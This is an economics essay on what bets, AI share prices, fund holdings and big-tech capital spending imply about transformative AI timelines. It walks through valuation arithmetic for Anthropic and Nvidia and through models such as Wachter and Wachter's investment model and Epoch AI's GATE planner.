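Two people betting on whether the world will end can avoid the problem of a worthless payout if the one who doesn't expect it to end pays first. In 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030. Yudkowsky could spend the $100 right away, and he didn't need anyone else to agree with him.

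How likely must doom be for this to be a good deal for him? Let p be the chance that the world ends before he has to pay, and r the real interest rate at which he discounts future payments. He breaks even when $100 now is worth as much as the repayment he expects to make 13 years later:

100 = (1 − p) × 200 / (1 + r)^13

so that

p = 1 − (1 + r)^13 / 2.

The break-even chance of doom is 50% at a real interest rate of zero, about 27% at 3%, and zero at 5.5%, the rate at which $100 doubles in 13 years. The bet is therefore the same as a loan at 5.5% above inflation that the borrower doesn't have to repay if the world ends. Someone short of cash might accept it without believing in doom, so the terms alone aren't enough to infer what Yudkowsky believed.

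He benefits only if he spends the money before the world ends. If he invested the $100 at 3% and the world survived, he would have $147 in 2030 and owe $200, a loss of $53. If the world ended, the invested money would be no use to him.

If the world ends, Caplan loses only the pleasure of spending $100 beforehand. His main risk is that the world survives and Yudkowsky doesn't pay. Yudkowsky could be dead or broke by then, or the two could disagree about whether some disaster counts as the end of the world. If Caplan could have earned 3% a year elsewhere, the bet is worth making only if he thinks he has at least a 73% chance of being repaid.

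Collateral is the usual protection against default, but it would defeat the purpose here, because leaving $200 with a third party until 2030 would give Yudkowsky less to spend before then. The arrangement works only if the lender trusts the borrower, and that limits its size. A public reputation may well be enough to secure $200, but few lenders would give a stranger $10 million on the same terms, especially if he says he doesn't expect to be alive when repayment is due.

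Ordinary loans are a poor substitute. Banks rarely lend large sums without security when most of the repayment is due at least 15 years later. A 30-year mortgage comes closest, but repayments start immediately and the loan is secured against the house. Chow and colleagues suggested that people who expect transformative AI soon should consider borrowing to fund AI safety work now, which would make sense even if markets never agreed with them. When a commenter asked Yudkowsky whether he would recommend this, he said not until timelines were "even blatantly shorter", long-term loans were available and there was something useful to do with the money.

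The terms also cover only transformative AI that causes extinction. If AI makes everyone rich by 2030, Yudkowsky still has to pay, though $200 would then mean very little to either of them. Someone who expected abundance might therefore accept the same terms as someone who expected extinction, because the debt would be trivial if everyone were rich and would never be repaid if everyone were dead.

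## What do AI share prices and investors' holdings imply?

Someone who expects AI to transform the economy can buy shares in the companies that build it instead of shorting bonds or betting against an economist. Many investors have done so. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). But a high share price can come from many beliefs about AI, some of them unrelated to when transformative AI will arrive.

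### Why faster growth can lower a share price

A share is worth its owner's portion of the company's expected future profits, discounted for delay and risk. Transformative AI could increase those profits, but it could also lower what people will pay for them today if they expect to be richer in the future. Andrews and Farboodi focused on bonds to avoid having to separate these two effects.

Suppose a share in the whole economy will pay a dividend of $1 next year, and the dividend then grows as fast as consumption. Ignoring risk, its price is

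1 / (ρ + σg − g)

where, as in the Ramsey rule, ρ is impatience, g is growth and σ is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. With ρ at 4%, the prices are:

| σ | 2% growth | 5% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $33 | $67 |
| 1 | $25 | $25 |
| 2 | $17 | $11 |

News that growth will rise from 2% to 5% could therefore double the share's price, leave it unchanged or cut it by a third. An AI company's profits could grow much faster than the economy, which would make a rise in its share price more likely. Its profits could also grow more slowly than the economy if competition passed most of the benefits of AI to customers.

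Extinction would make the share worthless, so with σ at 1, a 1% annual chance of extinction lowers its price from $25 to $20. A 1% annual chance that a government seizes the company without compensation lowers the share price by the same amount, but bondholders might still get their money.

Shareholders could also lose out without any seizure. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the votes and that a separate trust elects four of its seven directors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can weigh other aims against profit. If it built transformative AI, they might charge less than they could. An investor who expects AGI in 2030, followed by a government takeover, should pay less for AI shares than one who expects decades of merely useful software.

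### AI shares as insurance

People buy home insurance even though they lose money on it on average, because it pays out when they need the money most. Someone who fears losing her wages to AI has a similar reason to own AI shares. In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen (2026) models how this demand for insurance could raise the price of AI shares above what expected profits justify.

In the model, there is a small chance each year of a "singularity", a sudden jump in AI productivity that raises total consumption by 50%. Ordinary households' share of consumption halves, however, so they end up consuming 25% less. With the model's value of 4 for σ, an extra dollar is then worth about three times as much to them. Dividends on AI shares more than triple, while those on other shares rise by only 20%. AI shares therefore pay most when households are short of money. The model gives these ratios of price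 to annual dividends:

| Annual chance of a singularity | Chance that it causes extinction | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

In the model, a 1% annual chance of a singularity makes AI shares twice as expensive as other shares relative to their dividends. Part of this gap reflects the faster dividend growth that a singularity would bring. If a singularity left households' consumption unchanged, they wouldn't need insurance against it, and the price-dividend ratios would be about 11.8 for AI shares and 9.7 for other shares. AI shares would then be only about 20% more expensive, so most of the premium comes from their value as insurance. Extinction risk shrinks the premium because households can't benefit from the insurance if they don't survive.

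The premium also depends on households being unable to trade the stakes held by founders and early investors. If they could, they could insure themselves properly, and most of the premium would disappear. Anthropic's listing loosened this restriction slightly, since the company sold the public about 7% of its shares.

If Chen is right, high share prices are weaker evidence that investors expect large profits, but still evidence that they take transformative AI seriously. A 1% annual chance adds up to 26% over 30 years. However, ordinary optimism about sales could produce the same prices.

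There is little direct evidence for the premium. Chen notes that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but admits that some of this reflects earnings growth. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, doesn't fit the theory well. It was worth almost $6 trillion on 6 October 2026, yet its shares were close to their cheapest in years by conventional measures of value, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia on Verge of Becoming First Company With $6 Trillion Market Value* (2026). AI agents wrote most of Chen's paper, and Chen warns that one of its propositions, about when households would block AI development, is incorrect as written, although the pricing results don't depend on that proposition.

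### Latest valuations

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each. That price valued the company at about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion including shares that employees and investors have the right to acquire, according to The Tech Portal. The shares last traded at $126 on 4 December, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Climb 4.1%*.

Nvidia's market value had fallen to $3.35 trillion by the same day, according to Mint's *Google surpasses Nvidia in market cap*, putting it behind Apple and Alphabet, Google's parent company. OpenAI was still private when Anthropic listed. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI was seeking new investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, but that was an asking price, which is weaker evidence than a price investors have paid.

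| Company | Latest value | Earlier value |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $3.35 trillion (4 December 2026) | Almost $6 trillion (6 October 2026) |
| Anthropic, existing shares | $1.7 trillion (4 December 2026) | $1.1 trillion (offer price) |
| Anthropic, fully diluted | $2.3 trillion (4 December 2026) | $1.5 trillion (offer price) |
| OpenAI | $1.4 trillion sought (September 2026) | $852 billion (March 2026) |

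### How much profit does $1.5 trillion imply?

We can work backwards from a company's value to the profit its buyers need. Suppose investors who value Anthropic at $1.5 trillion want a return of 12% a year, receive no dividends, and expect to sell in ten years at 25 times annual earnings. The company will then have to be worth

$1.5 trillion × 1.12^10 = $4.66 trillion,

and dividing by 25 gives an annual profit of about $186 billion. The answer changes a good deal with the assumptions:

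| Required annual return | Sale at 15 times earnings | Sale at 25 times | Sale at 35 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | $216 billion | $130 billion | $93 billion |
| 12% | $311 billion | $186 billion | $133 billion |
| 16% | $441 billion | $265 billion | $189 billion |

If buyers accept a return of 5% a year because they value the shares as insurance, the implied profit falls to $98 billion. If Anthropic issues 3% more shares each year to pay for computing, the implied profit rises to $250 billion, because each existing share is entitled to a smaller part of the profit. At the 4 December price, the original assumptions imply a profit of about $283 billion.

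Few companies have ever earned $186 billion in a year. Alphabet earned about $132 billion in 2025, and Apple about $112 billion in its 2025 fiscal year. But Nvidia will probably earn more than $186 billion in its fiscal year ending in January 2027. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that Nvidia forecasts $130 billion of revenue for the last quarter, which would bring the year's total to about $424 billion. At the previous fiscal year's profit margin of roughly 55%, Nvidia would earn about $233 billion.

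Anthropic is much further from justifying its share price. In the third quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. If it eventually keeps a quarter of its revenue as profit, it will need revenue of about $745 billion a year, 11 times its current rate, which means growing 27% a year for a decade. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Price Up 8.3%* mentions an analysis, made after the shares had risen, that put the required revenue at roughly $1 trillion.

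Such growth would be extraordinary for a company, but it doesn't require transformative AI. World output is about $117 trillion a year, so $745 billion is about 0.6% of it. If world output grew by 30%, it would add $35 trillion in one year. Anthropic could reach $745 billion by taking a modest share of what businesses already spend on software and office work, while the economy grew at its usual rate.

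But the price doesn't rule out a belief in transformative AI either. A valuation averages over possible futures, so a 10% chance of $1.9 trillion in annual profit and a 90% chance of nothing would support the same price as a guaranteed $186 billion. A company earning $1.9 trillion a year would probably have changed the world. An investor who sees a small chance of that outcome could pay $83 a share, and so could one who expects the company to become a very successful software business.

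Nvidia's share price implies less optimism. On the same assumptions, its market value of $3.35 trillion requires an annual profit of $416 billion in ten years, or about 6% growth a year from the estimate of $233 billion. The growth required is even lower because Nvidia pays dividends and buys back its own shares. Investors seem to expect its growth to slow sharply, or its profit to fall before it recovers. Either expectation would be surprising if they were confident that transformative AI was near and would run on Nvidia's chips.

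### Price swings that have little to do with AI timelines

Anthropic's shares hit a low of $73.85 on 25 November, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. Nine days later they were 71% higher. If the required return and the earnings multiple stayed fixed, the profit investors expected in 2036 must have risen from $166 billion to $283 billion. It is hard to think of any news that would justify such a large change. CoinGape's *Anthropic Stock Surges Nearly 9%, Reaches New All-Time High* linked part of the rise to Anthropic's research on encryption and part to its possible entry into the Nasdaq-100. If it joins, funds that track the index will have to buy its shares, whatever their managers think of AI.

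Many shareholders who might consider Anthropic's share price too high can't sell yet. Most existing shareholders have agreed to wait up to 180 days, and some up to a year, although they can sell about 3.6 billion shares earlier. A strategist at Truist, an investment firm, said he wouldn't treat the listing as "a verdict on AI", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). A Truist study of 32 of the largest listings found that more than half of the stocks fell by at least 50% at some point in their first year. Professional analysts also disagree about Anthropic's value, with HSBC setting a target price of $90 and Singular Research $181.90.

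Nvidia's fall is even less useful as a forecast, because it mostly reflects a management scandal rather than an expectation of longer AI timelines. The company lost more than 40% of its value in two months, while its quarterly revenue doubled from a year earlier to $115.8 billion. In that time its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over his personal conduct and then returned, and the company delayed a quarterly filing because of weaknesses in its internal controls. Investors were also worried about AI companies' debts and tougher regulation.

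### Do shares respond to new models?

Comparing share prices shortly before and after AI news should remove some of this noise. Andrews and Farboodi applied their method for bond yields to the S&P 500 and to Nvidia, which they chose because several leading AI developers use its chips. Both moved around model releases much as they did around randomly chosen dates, apart from brief exceptions early in the window. This was true whether the release had moved Metaculus's forecast for AGI earlier or later.

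The test could easily miss a real effect. Suppose Nvidia's price typically moves by 3% a day. Over 60 trading days, random movements would add up to about 23%, and averaging over the 17 releases with good news about progress would reduce this only to about 6%, even if the periods didn't overlap. The test would reliably detect a response in Nvidia's shares only if it averaged more than 10%. For the S&P 500, assuming typical moves of 1% a day, the threshold would be about 4%.

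The test's failure to find a response in share prices is therefore compatible with the falls in bond yields. If investors discounted profits at a rate 0.1 percentage points lower, the $25 share in the earlier example would gain only about 2.6%, too little for the test to detect.

Progress in AI can lower a particular company's share price. On 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released its R1 model, Nvidia's shares fell 17% and the company lost almost $600 billion in market value. Many investors feared that developers would need fewer chips if they could build strong models so cheaply. An average of share-price reactions to all model releases would mix reactions like this with cases where a better model led investors to expect more demand for chips.

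### Is it a bubble?

If AI shares are in a bubble, we can infer even less from their prices about what investors expect from the technology. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Zen Chen, 2026) defines a bubble as the part of a price that expected profits can't explain. A bubble can persist even when investors recognise it, as long as they expect to sell to someone else at a higher price. If they require a 12% return and see a 10% chance each year that the bubble will burst and leave nothing, it has to grow by about 24% each year it survives, because 0.9 × 1.244 = 1.12.

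Wang and Chen propose combining several tests:

- Estimate a company's value from its future cash flows and see how far the price exceeds it.
- Look for explosive growth in the price, or for growth that accelerates with increasingly rapid swings.
- Measure hype in news and investor sentiment, and how many new shares companies are selling.
- Check whether spending on data centres is likely to pay for itself.

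The first test depends heavily on the required return. Suppose an analyst requires a 12% return and values Anthropic's future profits at $1.1 trillion today, so that a price of $1.5 trillion looks 36% too high. With a required return of 10%, the same profits would be worth $1.32 trillion if they were ten years away, and the excess would shrink to 14%. Tests based on price patterns don't need this assumption, but they can't show that fast growth is unjustified. They also need a long price history, and Anthropic had only 11 days of trading by 4 December.

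Wang and Chen set out a design for these tests, but they base their verdict on a review of existing evidence. They see AI as a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". They think real revenue and high profit margins support much of the value of the largest chip and cloud companies. They are more worried about speculative data centres, AI application companies with thin profits, and private model developers, which still included Anthropic in May 2026.

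Even clear evidence of a bubble would reveal little about when transformative AI will arrive. Investors overpaid for internet companies in the late 1990s, and the internet still became central to the economy. AI developers could be overpriced today and lose most of their profits to competition, even if transformative AI arrived in 2035.

### What fund managers say and what they hold

Unlike share prices, surveys and public filings show who is betting on AI. In Bank of America's October 2025 survey of fund managers, 54% said that AI shares were in a bubble. They may still have held these shares, because a manager who avoids a rising share may lose clients before the bubble bursts. If Nvidia makes up 7% of a manager's benchmark index but only 5% of her fund, she is betting against Nvidia relative to the index, even if it is one of her largest holdings.

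Large investment managers in the United States must list their holdings in a quarterly filing called Form 13F, due within 45 days of the end of the quarter. It covers US-listed shares and some options, but managers don't have to report most short positions, stakes in private companies, ordinary government bonds or cash. A fund with $100 million of Nvidia shares and a short position twice as large could therefore appear in the filing only as an owner.

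The delay is a serious problem now because the filings due in November 2026 show what managers held on 30 September, before Nvidia lost over 40% of its value and before Anthropic listed. Managers don't have to disclose their year-end holdings until February 2027, and even those filings won't show what they bought and sold between the two dates.

It is easy to misread both the size of an option position and the reason for holding it. Michael Burry, who became famous for betting against the US housing market before 2008, reported options to sell five million shares of the software company Palantir at the end of September 2025. His filing listed the position at $912 million because managers report the value of the underlying shares, but Burry said he had paid only $9.2 million. He also held options to sell Nvidia shares. He publicly criticised the AI boom, partly because he thought large technology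 companies were exaggerating their profits by spreading the cost of chips over too many years. That criticism could be correct whether AGI arrives within a few years or decades from now.

We can't infer a short seller's reasoning from their results either. Anyone betting against Nvidia in November 2026 probably made money, but a scandal about its chief executive isn't evidence that a sceptical view of AI was right.

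Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the investment fund Situational Awareness LP after publishing a series of essays in 2024 which argued that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. By August 2025 the fund had more than $1.5 billion, and its strategy was to buy shares in companies that would benefit from AI, such as chip makers and power suppliers, along with some private AI companies. Some wealthy people were therefore willing to back an investor with very short timelines, but the fund was too small to move the market much towards his forecast. Even ten times that amount would be less than 0.5% of Nvidia's value in December 2026.

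Nobody could work out that forecast from the fund's holdings either. An investor who expects AGI in 2027 might buy shares in a power company because data centres will need electricity. An investor who expects AGI in 2060 might buy the same shares if she thinks demand for electricity will double by 2029 and plans to sell then. A third might agree with Aschenbrenner about 2027 but own no AI shares because he expects the government to take over the companies. Options give slightly more information about timing because they have expiry dates, but they show when a fund expects a share price to move, which could be years before AGI. The best evidence of when Aschenbrenner expected AGI is still what he wrote in 2024.

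## What would the total flow of capital into AI show?

When a fund buys $100 million of Nvidia shares on the stock exchange, another investor sells them and Nvidia receives nothing. The trade may change the share price, but it doesn't put more resources into AI. A company raises new money only when it issues securities or borrows, and it uses labour and materials only when it pays for things like chips, buildings and power.

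### Adding up the money once

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle do most of the spending. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) collects figures for all five from company filings and forecasts. Their combined capital expenditure stayed at around $150 billion in 2022 and 2023, then rose to $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025. By October 2026, the four largest planned to spend $720–740 billion that year, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Oracle's forecast of $65 billion brings the total to about $795 billion.

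No company has published a formal budget for 2027. Wachter and Wachter use contracts, leases and revenue forecasts to estimate spending of $1,090 billion that year. Bank of America's estimate for the largest cloud companies is $1,163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). SpaceX, which now builds AI data centres, plans to spend $88 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

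Wang and Chen cite Stanford's AI Index, which put private investment in US AI companies at $286 billion in 2025. Anthropic's listing raised another $81 billion in November 2026. LaC News24 reports that the five technology companies sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and that Goldman Sachs expects their debt to grow by $400 billion in 2027. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Alphabet also plans to raise $85 billion from investors, and Meta $95 billion.

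The percentages in this table are shares of US GDP for the year.

| Flow ($ billion) | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure, five companies | 226 (0.8%) | 381 (1.2%) | 795 (2.5%) | 1,090 (3.4%), estimate |
| Capital expenditure, SpaceX | – | – | 88 (0.3%) | 278 (0.9%), plan |
| Private investment in US AI companies | – | 286 (0.9%) | – | – |
| Anthropic's listing | – | – | 81 (0.3%) | – |
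| Borrowing, five companies | – | – | 218 (0.7%), to September | 400 (1.2%), forecast |
| New securities, Alphabet and Meta | – | – | 180 (0.6%), planned | – |

Adding up a whole column would count some money twice, because the first two rows show money when companies spend it and the others show money when companies raise it. If Alphabet raises $85 billion and buys servers with it, the same $85 billion appears in both places. Anthropic pays cloud companies for computing, so some of the money it raises may help pay for a data centre already in the first row. Meta's plan is even more circular, because Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which sell AI chips, are supporting it.

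The best total for 2026 counts only capital expenditure and comes to about $880 billion. Some of that has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud business, for instance, accounted for only about two-thirds of the company's spending in the third quarter. But the total leaves out smaller owners of data centres, such as CoreWeave. The companies it counts build and sell worldwide, so world output of about $117 trillion is a fairer comparison than US GDP. The total is less than 0.8% of world output.

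### What the spending has to earn

Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026) gives the four largest companies' plans as they stood in the spring, which were close to the latest ones. Suppose they spend $725 billion every year on equipment that lasts five years, and want a 10% return. To pay for one year's purchases, they need to earn

725 × 0.10 / (1 − 1.10^−5) = $191 billion

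in each of the next five years. After five years of this, they will have five sets of purchases in use and will need $956 billion a year.

The companies must have that amount left after paying for electricity, staff and other running costs. If those costs took 40% of revenue, the companies would need about $1.6 trillion in revenue. How long the equipment lasts doesn't change the answer much. The $956 billion becomes $915 billion with a four-year life and $999 billion with six years, the life that Alphabet assumes for its servers. A required return of 15% would raise the $956 billion to $1,081 billion. Spending the 2027 estimate of $1,090 billion every year would instead raise it to about $1.4 trillion.

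Current revenue is far lower. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon's cloud business had revenue of $46 billion and Google's had $31 billion. Microsoft's Azure had $33 billion, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026). Together that is about $440 billion a year, much of it unrelated to AI, and about $157 billion more than a year before. Even if all of that growth came from AI, it would be only a tenth of $1.6 trillion. Cloud growth leaves out what AI adds to advertising revenue, which matters a lot to Meta. Adding Anthropic's revenue would count some money twice, because Anthropic pays part of its revenue to cloud companies.

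But the companies don't need $956 billion yet, because they haven't been spending this much for five years. The five companies' spending from 2024 to 2026 requires about $370 billion a year. If the three cloud businesses grew by 40% a year, they would reach $1.7 trillion in four years. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors that its cloud business could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and reach a trillion dollars of revenue in five to ten years. Fitzgerald counts how often each company mentions superintelligence when it reports its results, and found no mentions by Amazon or Google.

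A large but ordinary technology could pay for this investment. The $956 billion is 0.8% of world output. If AI raised world output by 3% over ten years, adding about 0.3 percentage points to annual growth, the world would produce an extra $3.5 trillion a year, and the AI companies would need to keep 27% of it. They would need a smaller share if some of their revenue replaced spending on other software.

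The spending conflicts with some sceptical forecasts. Wachter and Wachter cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by about 0.7% over ten years. Applied to the whole world, that gain would be worth roughly $820 billion a year, which is less than the companies need even if they captured all of it. So the companies seem to expect considerably larger gains than Acemoglu did, but growth far below 30%.

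### What Wachter and Wachter infer

Wachter and Wachter ask how productive AI would have to become for the spending to make sense. In their model, firms invest until the last dollar just pays for itself, so if the AI sector becomes m times as productive, firms want m times as much AI capital.

They assume that the $155 billion the five companies spent in 2022 only replaced equipment that had worn out. If a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, the companies owned $620 billion of it. Their spending from 2024 to 2027, $2,452 billion including the estimate for 2027, then had to replace a year's wear on the old equipment, expand the stock and maintain the larger stock for three years:

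620 × (0.25 + (m − 1) + 0.75m) = 2,452

This gives an m of about 2.7. If spending in 2027 merely matched the paper's figure for 2026, m would still be 2.4.

AI made up about 3% of US output before the boom, so making the sector 2.7 times as productive raises GDP by only about 5%. Spread over 2024 to 2030, that adds 0.8 percentage points to annual growth. The 5% increase is roughly $1.5 trillion of extra output a year, close to the $1.6 trillion of revenue in the payback calculation.

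Wachter and Wachter get their more dramatic results by also assuming a 50% chance of another boom of the same size in 2029 and again in 2030.

| Further booms | Probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

They chose 50% because it represents the greatest uncertainty, and they note that industry forecasts vary enormously. The model would fit the spending up to 2027 equally well with a 10% chance in each year, so the spending isn't evidence for 50%. At 10%, the chance of two further booms would fall from 25% to 1%.

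Wachter and Wachter use share prices to estimate the chance of a boom in each year after 2030. They assume that investors want a real return of 8%. S&P 500 companies pay dividends of about 1% of their share prices, so dividends have to grow by about 7% a year. Attributing that growth to AI implies a 4% chance of a boom each year. However, companies also return money to shareholders by buying back shares. If buybacks were worth another 1.5% a year, the required growth would fall to 5.5% and the annual chance of a boom to about 3%.

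The model also predicts only a small effect on interest rates, because uncertain growth gives people a reason to save. Even in an extreme version where AI makes up the whole economy, the safe real rate rises by about half a percentage point. If that is right, managers could be expecting a lot of growth from AI even when long-term yields are not unusually high.

All of this is evidence of what managers believe, and their shareholders seem less convinced. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft lost about $900 billion in market value in one day in October, after reporting their results. In *Russell’s Teapot*, Storm (2026) argues that the boom is a bubble at its peak. He cites AI companies running short of cash, a growing price war and trouble in private credit, and he expects the productivity gains to disappoint. Wachter and Wachter accept that managers may be collectively too optimistic, as they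 were about fibre-optic cables in the late 1990s.

### What a planner expecting full automation would spend

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) describes a model in which investment buys computing power and research, more computing power lets AI do more kinds of work, and the extra output pays for more investment. A single imaginary planner makes all the decisions, aiming to maximise the benefit the world's population gets from consumption over time.

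*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) estimates that, with the default settings, the planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025. That is 24% of world output and about 65 times what the five companies spent that year. The figure is so high mainly because the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year. If AI could do all of their work, reaching full automation even one year sooner would be worth an enormous investment.

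Several assumptions raise the number. One is that enough computing power eventually automates every task, including manual work that would in practice need robots. Another is that training data never runs out. A third is that the planner knows how much computing power each task requires. The planner also counts every benefit to society as a return on the investment, whereas a company would count only what its customers paid.

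Potlogea and Ho relaxed some of these assumptions. The initial investment barely changed when developers received only part of the benefit of their research. When the planner also faced a 50% chance that AI would never be able to automate more than 30% of tasks, investment fell to about 15% of world output, still around 40 times what the five companies spent.

Potlogea and Ho see the gap as some evidence that the world is investing too little in AI. But investors may instead expect less from automation than the model assumes, and they may have good reasons. With its default settings, the model also predicts growth of 23% in 2027, which even Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely.

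A planner is also a poor stand-in for a company. *GATE* (2025), the technical paper behind the model, includes no competition between firms, no wages and no interest rates. A real company that believed in full automation would have to persuade lenders, and might expect rivals to copy its work or governments to tax its profits. Epoch AI warns in the model's documentation that the quantitative predictions are unreliable and are not the organisation's own forecasts. Actual spending is so far below the planner's that investors as a group probably don't expect full automation soon with anything like the confidence built into the model, although a gap of 40 or 65 times can't be converted into a probability.

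### Rivalry between companies

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of transformative AI within 30 years at 25%. She thinks companies would have a 60% chance of spending this much on AI if it were coming in that time and a 20% chance if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is 3, so her forecast rises to 50%. She should check the 20% carefully, because companies can have other reasons to spend.

One is fear of losing to a competitor. Wachter and Wachter cite Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), who showed that firms invest too much in total when the winner takes the whole market. Suppose five companies compete for a market worth $1 trillion, and each gives itself a 40% chance of winning. Each would pay up to $400 billion, so together they could spend $2 trillion on a market worth half that. To account for this, Wachter and Wachter repeated their calculation as if each company expected to be the only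 survivor. The implied rise in productivity was still large, from 2 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle.

That doesn't account for companies that spend to protect revenue they already have. Google's search business brings in about $250 billion a year, and its own AI answers already lead people to click on links less often. If Alphabet feared losing half of that revenue to a rival's chatbot, it would have good reason to spend tens of billions a year on AI, even if the spending only kept advertisers from leaving.

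The spending also reflects fewer independent opinions than its size suggests. *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (Kalyani and Li, 2026) found that all the recent growth in capital and research spending by listed US companies came from the largest companies that were positive about AI. These companies watch each other closely. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found no comparable jump at Apple, and suggests that most companies that adopt AI buy it as a service rather than build their own infrastructure.

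If rivalry raises the chance of such spending without transformative AI from 20% to 45%, the likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 1.3. The forecaster should then move from 25% to only 31%.

### A small chance of a huge gain

Managers might think transformative AI is unlikely and still invest in case it happens. Wachter and Wachter's model can test how far this goes. If there is a chance p that productivity will be m times as high next year, the amount of capital firms want is multiplied by

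(1 − p + p × m^(2/3))^(3/2).

A small chance of a moderate gain explains very little of the spending. A 4% chance of another 2.7-fold rise increases spending by only about 6%, while a 5% chance of a hundredfold rise would nearly triple it. A small chance of a gain can therefore explain the boom only if the gain is enormous, and a gain that large would probably count as transformative.

The spending would then be evidence that managers take transformative AI seriously, but it wouldn't distinguish well between managers who give it a 5% chance and those who give it a 30% chance, which moves the likelihood ratio towards 1.

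The argument also works only for gains that come soon. About 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure goes on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years. A company that expects transformative AI in 2040 has no reason to buy servers for it in 2026. Data centres, which make up the other 35%, last seven to 40 years. Even if a company based its investment on when it expected transformative AI, we couldn't tell from most of its purchases whether it expected the technology in 2040 or never.

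### Tax rules

Since 2025, US law has again allowed companies to deduct the full cost of new equipment from their taxable profits in the first year. At a tax rate of 21%, and if money can earn 10% elsewhere, deducting the cost at once instead of over five years is worth about 3.5% of the price, or about $25 billion on $725 billion.

This is far too little to explain why spending more than tripled in two years. The same rule applies to equipment that has nothing to do with AI, and companies haven't rushed to buy that. Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate by Pantheon Macroeconomics that investment in equipment would have fallen without AI. Tax rules therefore barely change the likelihood ratio.

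### Shortages of chips and power

Companies can't spend money on chips that nobody can deliver. Microsoft cut its 2026 plans by $5 billion because outside suppliers of computing capacity were late, according to Fitzgerald, and Google has more demand for its data centres than it can meet. Shortages can also raise prices, so that companies spend more without getting more computing power. Microsoft attributed $25 billion of its budget to higher prices for memory chips.

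Supply limits mainly weaken the argument that spending is too low for investors to expect transformative AI. Suppose a forecaster thinks that, with unlimited supplies, the chance of companies spending this little would be only 10% if transformative AI were ten years away, and 50% if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is 0.2, so the low spending is fairly strong evidence against transformative AI being ten years away. If she learns that companies couldn't have spent much more, she might raise the 10% to 40%. The ratio becomes 0.8, and the spending is hardly evidence at all.

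Contracts for future years can reveal more, because suppliers have time to expand. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, more than four times its planned capital expenditure for the year. These purchases include goods that it will sell to others. The commitments show that Alphabet expects strong demand for years, but its customers expect the same. By the spring, they had ordered $462 billion of cloud services that Google had yet to deliver, according to Fortune (2026). A company with that many orders can justify long contracts whatever it believes about transformative AI.

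### Patterns that would point to transformative AI

Spending on AI would be much stronger evidence if it exceeded what an ordinary technology could earn back. Suppose the most that AI companies could earn from an ordinary technology, after running costs, is 5% of world output, or about $5.9 trillion a year. If the assets they bought lasted five years and earned a 10% return, that would support spending of $4.4 trillion a year, about six times what the four largest companies plan to spend in 2026.

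Some people in the industry expect spending to approach that level soon. Wachter and Wachter quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as predicting "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029". Most analysts expect less. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows the consensus forecast for the companies that run the largest cloud data centres reaching about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then staying between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030. If investors expected AI to keep automating more of the economy, they should expect spending to keep rising, as it does in Goldman Sachs' estimate of $1.6 trillion by 2031.

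Spending above $4.4 trillion could still be a bubble. It would be more convincing evidence if companies were also using most of their new chips for research instead of selling the computing power, because they would be giving up revenue now for something they expected to be worth more later. The planner in Epoch AI's model does this, investing heavily long before AI produces much value.

The planner also moves resources away from conventional capital. A manufacturer who expected AI to redesign every factory within ten years would be reluctant to build one that takes 30 years to pay for itself. A general fall in investment in long-lived assets outside AI would therefore be a useful sign of such expectations, and rivalry between technology companies couldn't easily explain it.

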